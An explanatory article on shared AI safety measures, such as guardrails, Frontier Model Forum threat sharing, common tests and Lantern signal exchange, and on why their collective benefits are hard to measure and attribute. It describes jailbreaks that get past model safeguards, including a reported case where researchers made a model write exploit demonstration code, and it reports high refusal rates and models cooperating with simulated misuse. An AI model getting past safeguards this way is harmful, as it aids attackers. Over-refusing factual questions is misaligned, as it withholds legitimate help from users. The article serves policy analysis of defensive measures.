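# Shared AI safety measures: collective benefits that are hard to observe and attribute

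## Shared safety measures and the kind of benefit they produce

Shared AI safety measures are precautions that several developers adopt or supply together to guard against harmful uses and failures of artificial intelligence. They include filters that block dangerous requests, tests that many companies run in the same way, warnings about attackers that one company passes to another, and standards that a group of companies agrees to follow. Most of the companies involved are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The main dangers the measures are meant to address are help with biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

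Companies spend money and staff time on these measures and sometimes lose customers because of them, while much of the protection goes to other people. For example, someone who has never used a chatbot benefits if a would-be poisoner cannot get a recipe from one. The collective benefit of a measure is the reduction in harm across the whole population, including people who do not use those companies' products. It is hard to establish how large that benefit is, or whether it exists at all, partly because the measures differ so much.

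### Four kinds of measure

A guardrail stops or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model that is already in service. Developers filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and train models to refuse certain requests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections. All twelve frameworks included some type of guardrail, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Every company has promised guardrails, but each builds and runs its own, and one company's filter may be much weaker than another's.

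In industry-wide testing, developers look for the same dangers using methods that others can repeat. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, publishes such methods on its website. Its *Publications* include a brief dated 7 July 2026 on testing models in several languages for risks from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

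The Forum also runs a closed channel for reports of threats and flaws. Its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out what they exchange. They report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a guardrail); threats, such as likely attackers and their methods; and capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A company that receives a report may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

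An agreed standard is a rule of conduct that several companies accept. One current example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a non-binding code written to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, who commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. They must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Six American companies have since promised to meet regularly and write common safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

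### Public goods, club goods and side effects

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can easily keep people out. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four combinations of these properties with cases from world affairs, and each has a counterpart in AI safety.

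| Type | Rival? | Excludable? | Case from world affairs | Counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A cross-border oil reserve | A safety researcher's working hours |
| Club good | No | Yes | A satellite network | A threat report that only Forum members receive |
| Common good | Yes | No | Ocean fish stocks | Published test questions |
| Public good | No | No | Disease eradication | A published test method |

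A published test method is the clearest public good among shared safety measures, because many laboratories can follow it without using it up. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer because others can copy them. The paper proposes requiring developers to release a small open model alongside each frontier model. Outsiders could then develop tests on the small model and apply them to the large models of the same design.

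If a model trains on questions that testers later put to it, its score comes out too high, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. Each developer that lets the questions into its training data makes them less useful to everyone for comparing models. The benefit of shared testing can therefore last indefinitely if companies share the method, but use can destroy it if they share the questions.

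Threat reports are different because they are club goods. One company's reading of a report takes nothing from another, but the Forum withholds reports from outsiders. This is reasonable, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers as well as defenders, and the Forum considers some of the resources it plans to develop too sensitive for general release. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, made the same distinction in testimony in June 2026 between what the Forum puts on its website and what it shares through its private channel. A small developer outside the Forum therefore misses the warning. But if the warning helps a member stop an attack, the public benefits without having to join the Forum, so any safety that results is a public good.

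A filter that one company writes, owns and runs on its own servers is private property, but it also has externalities, which are effects of a decision on people who take no part in it and whose gains or losses the decision-maker does not count. Bengio and colleagues give an example of a harmful externality. When an AI system produces sexual images of a person without her consent, she suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. A filter that prevents the image spares her that harm, and she does not pay for the protection.

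*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to study how this affects spending when one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not paid for the full value its investment creates. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A shortfall is therefore to be expected where the company doing the safety work is not fully paid for it. Bystanders buy nothing from any of these firms, so they have no way to pay for the safety work.

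A spillover is the effect of a measure on those who did not adopt it, and it can be good or bad. Safety research usually has good spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that primary research has large upfront costs and substantial spillovers, and describes joint safety research as essentially a public good. The most important bad spillover is displacement, in which blocked users move to a less protected system, such as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The room for displacement depends on the measure's coverage, which is the share of relevant systems it applies to, weighted by how useful each system is to a would-be attacker.

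When a measure benefits many parties but only a few bear its costs, there is an incentive to free-ride, which means enjoying a collective benefit while leaving its cost to others. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the costs of robustness fall on the companies that slow development, narrow the uses they allow, or pay for standby capacity, while the benefits spread across many parties. A company that fears it will bear these costs alone may make only a conditional commitment, promising to take a safety measure if its rivals do, or for as long as they do.

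### Existence, observation and attribution

People who praise a shared measure may be claiming that it reduces harm, that someone can observe the reduction, or that a particular company deserves the credit. Each claim needs separate evidence.

Let H₁ be the harm that occurs with the measure in place and H₀ the harm that would have occurred without it. The collective benefit is then

B = H₀ − H₁.

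Investigators can in principle count H₁, but they can only estimate H₀, because it belongs to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure. They usually estimate it from similar places or times that lacked the measure. The benefit exists if B is greater than zero, and it is observable if somebody can get decent evidence about B. Attribution is the further step of assigning the outcome to its causes, or dividing credit for it among contributors.

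When a lifeguard pulls a drowning swimmer out of the sea in front of a crowded beach, everyone can see who was saved and who saved them. The benefits of a vaccine programme are harder to attribute. Health officials can compare vaccinated districts with similar unvaccinated ones and measure how many cases of measles the programme prevented. They cannot name one child who would otherwise have died, or say which neighbour's vaccination broke the chain of infection that would have reached her. The programme as a whole earns the credit, but nobody can divide that credit among individuals.

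A benefit can also exist without leaving any evidence. If a burglar sees a new lock and walks on, the household benefits but never finds out. In other cases, it is clear who deserves credit for a benefit but not how large the benefit was. If one authority maintains a town's only levee, that authority deserves credit for any flood damage the levee prevented, but without records of the river's height, nobody can tell how much damage that was.

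The case that needs the most care is a visible improvement that the measure did not cause. Suppose burglaries fall by a fifth in the year after a street sets up a neighbourhood watch, but also fall by a fifth in every other street in the city. The watch may have had no effect, even though the fall is real.

The benefits of AI guardrails are mostly hard to measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare across models. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view of risk management in general, and attribute the difficulty partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum says that its exchange of reports has led to concrete safety and security improvements at member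 firms. That may well be true, and the members are best placed to know, but the Forum gives no figures. Better safeguards are a step towards reducing harm, but showing that harm has fallen would require separate evidence.

### AI safety as a global public good

The fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI is a March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues, a group of sixteen from Oxford, Cambridge, Tsinghua University and several policy institutes. They separate a core good from the tools that help to supply it. The core good is that AI systems are safe and people can control them. Everyone benefits from it and nobody can be excluded, as with a stable climate. The tools, which include standards, test frameworks and expertise, may be rival or excludable even though the core good is neither. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies will tend to supply too little safety because they bear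 the costs of benefits that everyone shares.

The paper also distinguishes ways in which many parties' efforts add up. Some goods need broad contributions, as when the control of ozone-destroying chemicals required both the countries that made them and the countries that used them. Some depend on the weakest link. For example, a disease that one country fails to notice can spread to the rest. Others need a single success that everyone can use, and for AI the paper suggests a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. The type of good matters because one excellent laboratory can supply a breakthrough for the world but cannot make up for a weak link elsewhere.

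The paper's central tension is between treating AI safety as something that belongs to everyone and holding particular actors responsible for it. A small number of developers and states have most of the power to make AI safe or unsafe, and the usual argument is that this makes them responsible. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing safety as a global public good dilutes this responsibility by spreading it over all of humanity. They also see a risk to investment, since a company has less reason to develop safety advances if it must pay for them and then share them. They propose building up from national and regional rules, which keep it clear who is responsible for what, and reserving international agreements for problems that single organisations cannot handle.

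The distinction between core good and tools is convincing. The claim that safety knowledge is hard to keep private seems weaker, because it relies on AI safety researchers' habit of publishing openly, and the Forum's members-only channel is already an exception. The paper also acknowledges that safety research and capability research are often the same research. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings, for example, may help people both supervise it and make it more powerful. A company can then present an advance in capability as a public benefit. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how much harm has been prevented. It gives reasons to think that the benefits of AI safety would be widely shared, but does not establish whether any particular measure has produced such benefits.

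### What would make a claimed benefit false

A company cannot show a collective benefit just by reporting a year without disasters or a million refused requests. Several other things must be true, and evidence against any of them counts against the claim that there was a collective benefit.

The measure has to be in force. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the safety framework of one of the largest developers does not ensure that any risk is reduced, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. An outside audit, or a record of what the company did when a model crossed a threshold, is better evidence that a measure is in force than a signature on a standard, which shows only that the company made a promise.

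A filter also has to work against people who are trying to get past it. The success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a filter may stop casual or careless users but not the people of most concern.

A filter prevents harm only when the people it stops cannot get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a filter turns away forty people with harmful plans, and thirty of them get equally good help from an open-weight model. The developer's logs will contain forty refusals, but the filter has kept only ten people from getting help. If the open-weight model is better for their purposes than the one that refused them, the net effect could even be negative.

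A safety measure can only reduce harm if there was some harm to prevent. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk one system adds given the systems that already exist. If a model offers an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine does, a guardrail on it cannot reduce the danger by much, however well it works. Guardrails can also obstruct useful work. Bengio and colleagues note that action against suspicious accounts can hinder beneficial safety research. Any resulting harm also counts toward H₁.

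Finally, showing that sharing a safety measure prevents harm takes more evidence than showing that the measure itself does. If every developer would have built the same filter anyway, the agreement to adopt it may prevent no harm, even if the filters prevent a good deal. Timing can help show whether the agreement made a difference. If a company installed its filter a year before signing any agreement, and kept it after a rival dropped its own, that is a reason to credit the company rather than the agreement.

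## How one company's safeguards protect people who use other products

A safeguard at one company can protect people who use another company's product, or no AI product at all, in four ways. The company can report a flaw so that others fix it, pass on signals about an abuser, share tests that expose weak systems, or help make attacks so unrewarding that some people never attempt them. Each route has several steps, and most published figures count the early ones, such as signals sent or accounts closed, while few measure harm.

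### Reporting a flaw so that others can fix it

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so a flaw found in one product is a warning to every developer. The warning protects another developer's users only if that developer checks its own model, finds the same flaw, and fixes it before an attacker exploits it. It adds no protection if the developer had already found the flaw.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange such warnings under their 2025 agreement. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership. The Forum has published no figures on the exchange. Meserole reasonably told Congress that such channels should put usable information ahead of volume. A count of flaws that recipients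 confirmed and fixed would be more useful than a count of reports, which would mean little alone, and the Forum could probably publish it without revealing any jailbreak.

Members also use the channel to protect their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The copying method, adversarial distillation, trains a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. US officials reportedly estimate that it costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit. There is also a safety argument for sharing this information because, as Meserole points out, the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards.

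Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone until the controls ended. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

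That 99% measures the repair and is only weak evidence about harm. Anthropic also tested whether eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives a more serious account, in which researchers at Amazon and several other companies extracted information that was apparently useful for cyberattacks. But if Anthropic's tests are right, fixing Fable 5 alone left the same demonstration available from eight other models, so most of the benefit would have to come from fixing those too.

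Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that developers can agree on which reports are urgent. The early draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from 0 to 4, and combines scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
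- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is automatically rated level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. The Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system also grades capability gain, scope and ease of use.

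Scoring vulnerabilities against existing tools is a sensible way for a company to decide what to fix first, but it can weaken shared protection. If every model has the same vulnerability, each company can accurately score it zero and leave it unfixed.

Some warnings about safety flaws never reach other companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that give outsiders a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be admitted to a reward programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and get consent before telling anyone else, including other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

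### Passing on signals about abusive accounts and files

The best figures for any of the four routes come from outside frontier AI. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, runs a programme called Lantern. When a participating company finds abuse, it acts on its own service and then uploads a signal. The signal may be a web address, account details, a keyword, or a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets another company recognise a copy of a file without receiving it. Other participants look for matches on their own services, investigate each one, and act only if they find a breach of their own rules.

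Participants shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. About 58% were web addresses, 38% were hashes, and fewer than 7,000 were pieces of account information. Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content as a result. These figures exclude actions already taken by the company that sent the signal, so they roughly measure what sharing added. They may be too low, because reporting is voluntary and only 26 of the 31 participants supplied data.

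Closing an account doesn't necessarily prevent abuse, since the abuser may open another or may already have stopped. A few of the Tech Coalition's case studies report more than account closures. In one, the livestreaming site Twitch shared signals that led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be coercing boys into producing sexual images. He seemed to be the head coach of a children's football academy in Britain. Meta reported its findings, and British police later confirmed that they had arrested him. If the allegations are true, children at the academy are safer, whether or not they have ever used Twitch or Facebook.

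This is good evidence that harm was reduced, but weaker evidence that sharing information caused the reduction. Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, so police might have found the man anyway. In another case, signals from Meta helped the payments company Block find 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales of abuse material. Police made several arrests, but they were already investigating before Meta shared anything. Block's account closures do seem to be due to Lantern, since the Tech Coalition says the payments would have been hard to recognise as abuse without Meta's information.

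The yearly totals are hard to interpret. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* records action against 102,082 accounts and 135,077 web addresses. In 2025, account actions fell by 69% and web address actions by 80%, while actions against pieces of content rose two and a half times. The falls are more surprising because more companies were taking part and sharing results. Abuse may have declined, offenders may have learned to avoid detection, or companies may have counted differently. The Tech Coalition warns that changes from year to year partly reflect how companies process signals and track results. The fall in closed accounts therefore doesn't show that Lantern became much less useful.

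Sharing signals can also spread mistakes. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch, warned that signals lose context as they pass between companies. If several companies act on the same false signal, an innocent person may lose access to many services at once. Lantern reduces this risk by requiring each company to investigate for itself, but a company without enough trained staff may therefore get little from the programme.

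AI developers have so far played little part in Lantern. Participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, up from 327 the year before, all from social media companies. Most were links to services that use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. The Tech Coalition hopes to recruit more companies that offer AI products. Lantern shows that sharing signals can work between rival companies, but not how well it would work against someone trying to get help with a weapon from several chatbots. A chat may leave no file to match, and the person may use a different account on each service.

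### Using common tests to raise the lowest standard

A good safety test is expensive to develop because someone must decide which behaviour is dangerous, write the prompts, and check that the scoring works. A second developer can then use the test for much less. Sharing a test also makes results comparable, so customers and regulators can see which system is weakest, and its developer has a reason to improve it. People who use that system then benefit from a test that another developer paid for.

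In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it had expected to cooperate with simulated misuse. Each company got a check on its models from people who had not trained them and had no reason to be lenient. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it released that August, improved on misuse and several other problems, but OpenAI might have made the same improvements without the exchange. Neither company measured any effect on users.

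Government institutes have shared testing in a similar way. In early 2025, institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries tested two models in ten languages. Each contributed knowledge of its own language, and it would have been expensive for one institute to assemble all of that knowledge. They found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The exercise only identified this weakness, but a developer that acts on the finding could protect many people who do not speak English.

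Other shared tests show how much the weakest safeguards could improve. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tested 39 models under ordinary use and under attack, and all of them did worse under attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, and reported a wide spread. It also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so a developer with weak safeguards would find it hard to argue that the standard is technically impossible. To show that publishing such a ranking has improved safeguards, FAR.AI would need to repeat the tests and find that the weakest models had improved faster than they otherwise would have.

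### Making some attempts not worth starting

Someone who expects to fail may not try. Suppose an attacker values success at V, has a probability p of succeeding, and must spend c in money and effort. An attacker who cares only about expected gain will start if

p × V > c.

Suppose a fraud attempt costs $300 and brings in $5,000 if it succeeds. At a 10% chance of success, the fraudster's expected gain is $500, so he goes ahead. If better safeguards cut the chance to 4%, his expected gain falls to $200, which is less than the attempt costs, and he gives up. The people he would have defrauded benefit even if they have no connection with the company whose safeguards deterred him. A safeguard can also deter him by making an attempt take more work, such as weeks of looking for a jailbreak.

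There is reasonable evidence that some developers have made their models harder to jailbreak. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on the first model, and more than seven hours on the second. A casual attacker might well give up before then, but a determined group might keep going. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work.

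Cheaper attacks have the opposite effect. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time, and that this will probably change as AI automates more of the work. In the formula, V is small for a rural water company, but c is falling. Safeguards that keep c high could protect such a company even if it has never bought an AI product.

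None of these sources counts attacks that never began. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* acknowledges that the impact of safeguards that prevent abuse is inherently difficult to measure. This route has a plausible mechanism and some evidence that costs have risen, but no documented number of harms avoided.

### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Vaccine researchers have long had to measure how vaccination protects people who were not vaccinated. In *Study Designs for Dependent Happenings* (1991), Elizabeth Halloran and Claudio Struchiner separated several effects that a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people combines. Their approach compares two populations that are alike except that only one has a vaccination programme. The population without the programme is used to estimate what would have happened in the other if it had not had one.

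The same definitions work for companies that share safety reports, here called members. Risk is the proportion of harmful attempts that succeed. It is r₀ without any sharing, and with sharing it is rₘ for members and rₙ for non-members.

| Effect | Exact comparison | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Non-members with members, where the programme exists | rₙ − rₘ |
| Indirect | Services without any programme with non-members where it exists | r₀ − rₙ |
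| Total | Services without any programme with members where it exists | r₀ − rₘ |
| Overall | All services without any programme with all services where it exists | r₀ − average risk where it exists |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. If members receive a share s of all attempts, the overall effect is the indirect effect plus s times the direct effect. The effects here are differences in risk, which are easier to add than the percentage reductions vaccine studies often report.

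In a hypothetical example, ten services each face 100 harmful attempts, and 10% succeed, causing 100 harms in total. Five of the services then begin to share reports, while the number of attempts stays the same. The success rate falls to 4% at those five and to 8% at the other five, perhaps because some reports lead to arrests or to fixes that outsiders can copy.

- The direct effect is 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points.
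- The indirect effect is 10 − 8 = 2 points.
- The total effect is 10 − 4 = 6 points.
- Average risk is now 6%, so the overall effect is 10 − 6 = 4 points.

Members now suffer 20 harms and non-members 40. The programme has averted 40 of the original 100 harms, 30 among members and 10 among non-members.

Suppose an investigator has data only from after the programme began. She sees a success rate of 4% at members and 8% at non-members, multiplies the difference by the members' 500 attempts, and concludes that sharing averted 20 harms. It actually averted 40. She missed ten harms averted at non-members, and another ten at members because she assumed their risk without the programme would have been 8% rather than 10%.

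The error grows as the programme gets better at protecting outsiders. If success fell to 4% everywhere, the programme would have averted 60 harms, but her comparison would show no benefit. She needs an estimate of r₀, and once a programme affects every service, there may be no unaffected group to estimate it from.

### Where the comparison with herd immunity breaks down

In the example, non-members gain something like herd immunity. When enough people in a town are immune to measles, an infected visitor is less likely to start a chain of infection. An unvaccinated child is therefore less likely to be exposed to the virus, even though her own immunity hasn't changed.

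Part of this carries over to AI. If a shared signal leads to an arrest, the offender can no longer attack any service, much as a vaccinated person no longer passes on the disease. Jailbreaks also spread from person to person, and one that fails on most models may attract fewer users. In both cases, services outside the group face fewer or weaker attacks because of what members did.

But attackers look for weak targets, whereas a virus does not seek out unvaccinated people. BSR warned that abusers may gravitate towards smaller platforms, which often have fewer resources for moderation. The fraudster who gives up at a 4% chance of success has a reason to try a non-member where his chance is 8%, because he would expect to gain $400, more than his $300 cost.

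This can make outsiders worse off even when their defences have improved. In the example of the ten services, suppose the success rates stay at 4% for members and 8% for non-members, but 40 of the 100 attempts at each member move to non-members. Members then face 60 attempts each and suffer 12 harms between them. Non-members face 140 each and suffer 56 harms, more than the 50 they suffered before anyone shared reports. The programme still averts 32 harms overall, but all of the gain goes to members and their users.

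If the attackers behind those 200 attempts gave up instead, non-members would suffer 40 harms and the programme would prevent 48. The success rates and the direct and indirect effects per attempt are the same in both cases. An investigator therefore has to know how many attempts each service faced, as well as how many succeeded, to tell which case occurred.

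## How many developers must take part: weak systems, displacement and common failures

How much a group of careful developers can reduce harm depends on how attackers choose their targets. If attackers pick a service at random, each developer that joins the group reduces harm by about the same amount. If they look for the weakest service among ten developers, nine careful ones may make almost no difference until the tenth joins them. And if all ten rely on the same filter or testing firm, one mistake can affect all of them.

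### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules that matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it, and the rest add nothing. If xᵢ is what participant i contributes and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, the rules are as follows.

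| Rule | Formula | Everyday example | AI safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Neighbours filling sandbags | Reports of abusive accounts |
| Weakest link | X = smallest xᵢ | Farmers who each maintain a stretch of one sea wall | Refusals, if attackers can try every model |
| Best shot | X = largest xᵢ | Several doctors trying to diagnose one patient | A published test method |

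Reports of abusive accounts add up. If ten companies each find a hundred accounts, together they know of up to a thousand, depending on how many they find in common. Only one laboratory needs to develop a good test method, because others can copy it. Refusals are different because a person who wants dangerous instructions needs only one model that will supply them.

Many measures combine two of these rules. Finding a jailbreak that works on many models follows the best-shot rule, because one discovery can warn every developer. Fixing it follows the weakest-link rule, because attackers can keep using any model that hasn't been fixed. A threat-sharing channel can be very good at discovery and still prevent little harm if a few recipients are slow to fix their models.

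The rules also affect the temptation to free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A farmer who neglects his stretch of the sea wall floods his own fields along with everyone else's, whereas a laboratory can wait for another one to invent a good test. This is only mildly encouraging for AI guardrails. Unlike the farmer, a developer with a weak filter may never feel the loss, because most of the people its model harms may be strangers.

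### A model of attackers who look for the weakest service

Real attackers are a mixture. Some use whatever chatbot they already have, and others search for the one most likely to help. Let s be the share who find and use the weakest service, and suppose that the rest choose a service at random. The risk that an attempt succeeds is then

risk = s × (highest success rate) + (1 − s) × (average success rate).

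If s is 0, only the average matters, and every developer's improvement counts equally. If s is 1, only the weakest service matters.

Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time at each of ten services. Nine then adopt a safeguard that cuts the rate to 1%, while the tenth does nothing. The highest success rate is still 10%, but the average falls to (9 × 1% + 10%) ÷ 10 = 1.9%.

- If a fifth of attackers seek out the weakest service, risk falls to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1.9% = 3.5%.
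- If nine-tenths of them do, risk falls only to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1.9% = 9.2%.

When the tenth service adopts the safeguard too, risk falls to 1% in both cases. If few attackers seek out the weakest service, the first nine adopters together cut risk by about 6.5 percentage points and the last one by 2.5. If many do, the first nine cut it by only 0.8 points and the last one by 8.2. The last adopter reduces risk more than the first nine together when more than about 44% of attackers seek out the weakest service.

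So no fixed number of developers is always enough, and coverage alone is a poor guide. Coverage is the protected systems' share of the total weight of all systems, where a system's weight is its usefulness to an attacker. If the ten services are equally useful and nine have adopted the safeguard, coverage is 90% in both cases, but the risk is 3.5% in one and 9.2% in the other.

Which service counts as the weakest also depends on how useful its answers are to attackers. An old model that answers every question but gets the chemistry wrong does little to undermine a programme that covers all the capable models. The success rates in the formula should therefore measure how often attackers get help that advances their plans, not how often a model agrees to answer.

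The formula also assumes that each attacker makes one attempt. A more persistent attacker might try each of the ten services once. If the outcomes are independent, his chance of at least one success is 65% before anyone adopts the safeguard, 18% after nine services have adopted it, and just under 10% after all ten have. The first nine adoptions therefore account for most of the reduction, even though he still tries the unprotected service. But this depends on the unprotected service refusing him nine times out of ten. If it always helps him, he always succeeds, even when the other nine have adopted the safeguard.

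### How displacement distorts the figures

Displacement can also make a programme look better than it is. In the earlier example, ten services each faced 100 attempts and suffered 10 harms before five of them began to share reports. If 30 of the attempts at each member now move to a non-member, where one attempt in ten still succeeds, each non-member faces 130 attempts and suffers 13 harms, while each member suffers 4. Measured against the original 100 attempts per service, risk has fallen from 10% to 4% for members and risen from 10% to 13% for non-members.

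Total harms fell from 100 to 85, so the programme averted 15. An investigator who compares members with non-members would get 45, because she would see nine fewer harms at each member than at each non-member and multiply by the five members. Members suffered 30 fewer harms than before and non-members suffered 15 more. Her method adds those 15 extra harms to the benefit when it should subtract them.

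The same comparison gave too low a figure when sharing reports also protected outsiders. Data from after the programme began are therefore not enough to tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

### What research on crime says about displacement

Criminologists have debated for decades whether locks, cameras and better street lighting merely displace crime to nearby places, and the evidence is more favourable to such measures than critics suggest. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. In 102 of these evaluations, they could make some check for displacement or for its opposite, in which crimes that the measure did not target also fall. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 checks and the opposite in 27%, so neither appeared in at least 47%.

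The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, concludes from this and other research that displacement usually does not occur, and that when it does, it tends to be smaller than the gains. In the example of the ten services, non-members' extra harms cancel half of the members' gain, but the programme is still worth having.

The Center advises readers to treat these percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite. One evaluation could supply several checks, so 574 checks are much less informative than 574 separate studies would be. An evaluator can also miss displacement by looking in the wrong place. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) later reviewed the evidence on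 displacement from police work in small areas, but the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation rates confidence in that review as low.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two reasons why a measure might reduce crimes it does not target. Offenders do not know how far the extra risk extends, and they overestimate how much less rewarding particular crimes have become. Both could apply to AI. A fraudster who loses an account at one company may suspect that other companies are watching him too, particularly if he has heard that they exchange reports.

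But moving is much easier online. A burglar who gives up on one street has to travel to another and learn about it, while someone refused by one chatbot can paste the request into another within a minute and see immediately whether it will help. The crime studies are therefore better evidence about impulsive or casual misuse than about an organised group that has spent months planning an attack. The share of attackers who seek out the weakest service is probably low for casual misuse and high for such groups. If so, a few large developers can greatly reduce casual misuse by themselves, but protection against a serious weapons plot depends heavily on whether any capable system still lacks safeguards.

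### Open-weight models and the value of delay

That last system may well be an open-weight model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a filter after release. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, full coverage is no longer possible for that ability. Guardrails on closed models may therefore provide most of their benefit before an open-weight model gains the same ability.

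A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what the delay is worth. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability and an open-weight model gains it L months later. If misuse would cause h harms a month, guardrails on the closed models can avert at most

h × L

harms in that time. With two harms a month, a lag of six months is worth at most 12 harms and a lag of three months at most six. Guardrails that let some attackers through avert fewer.

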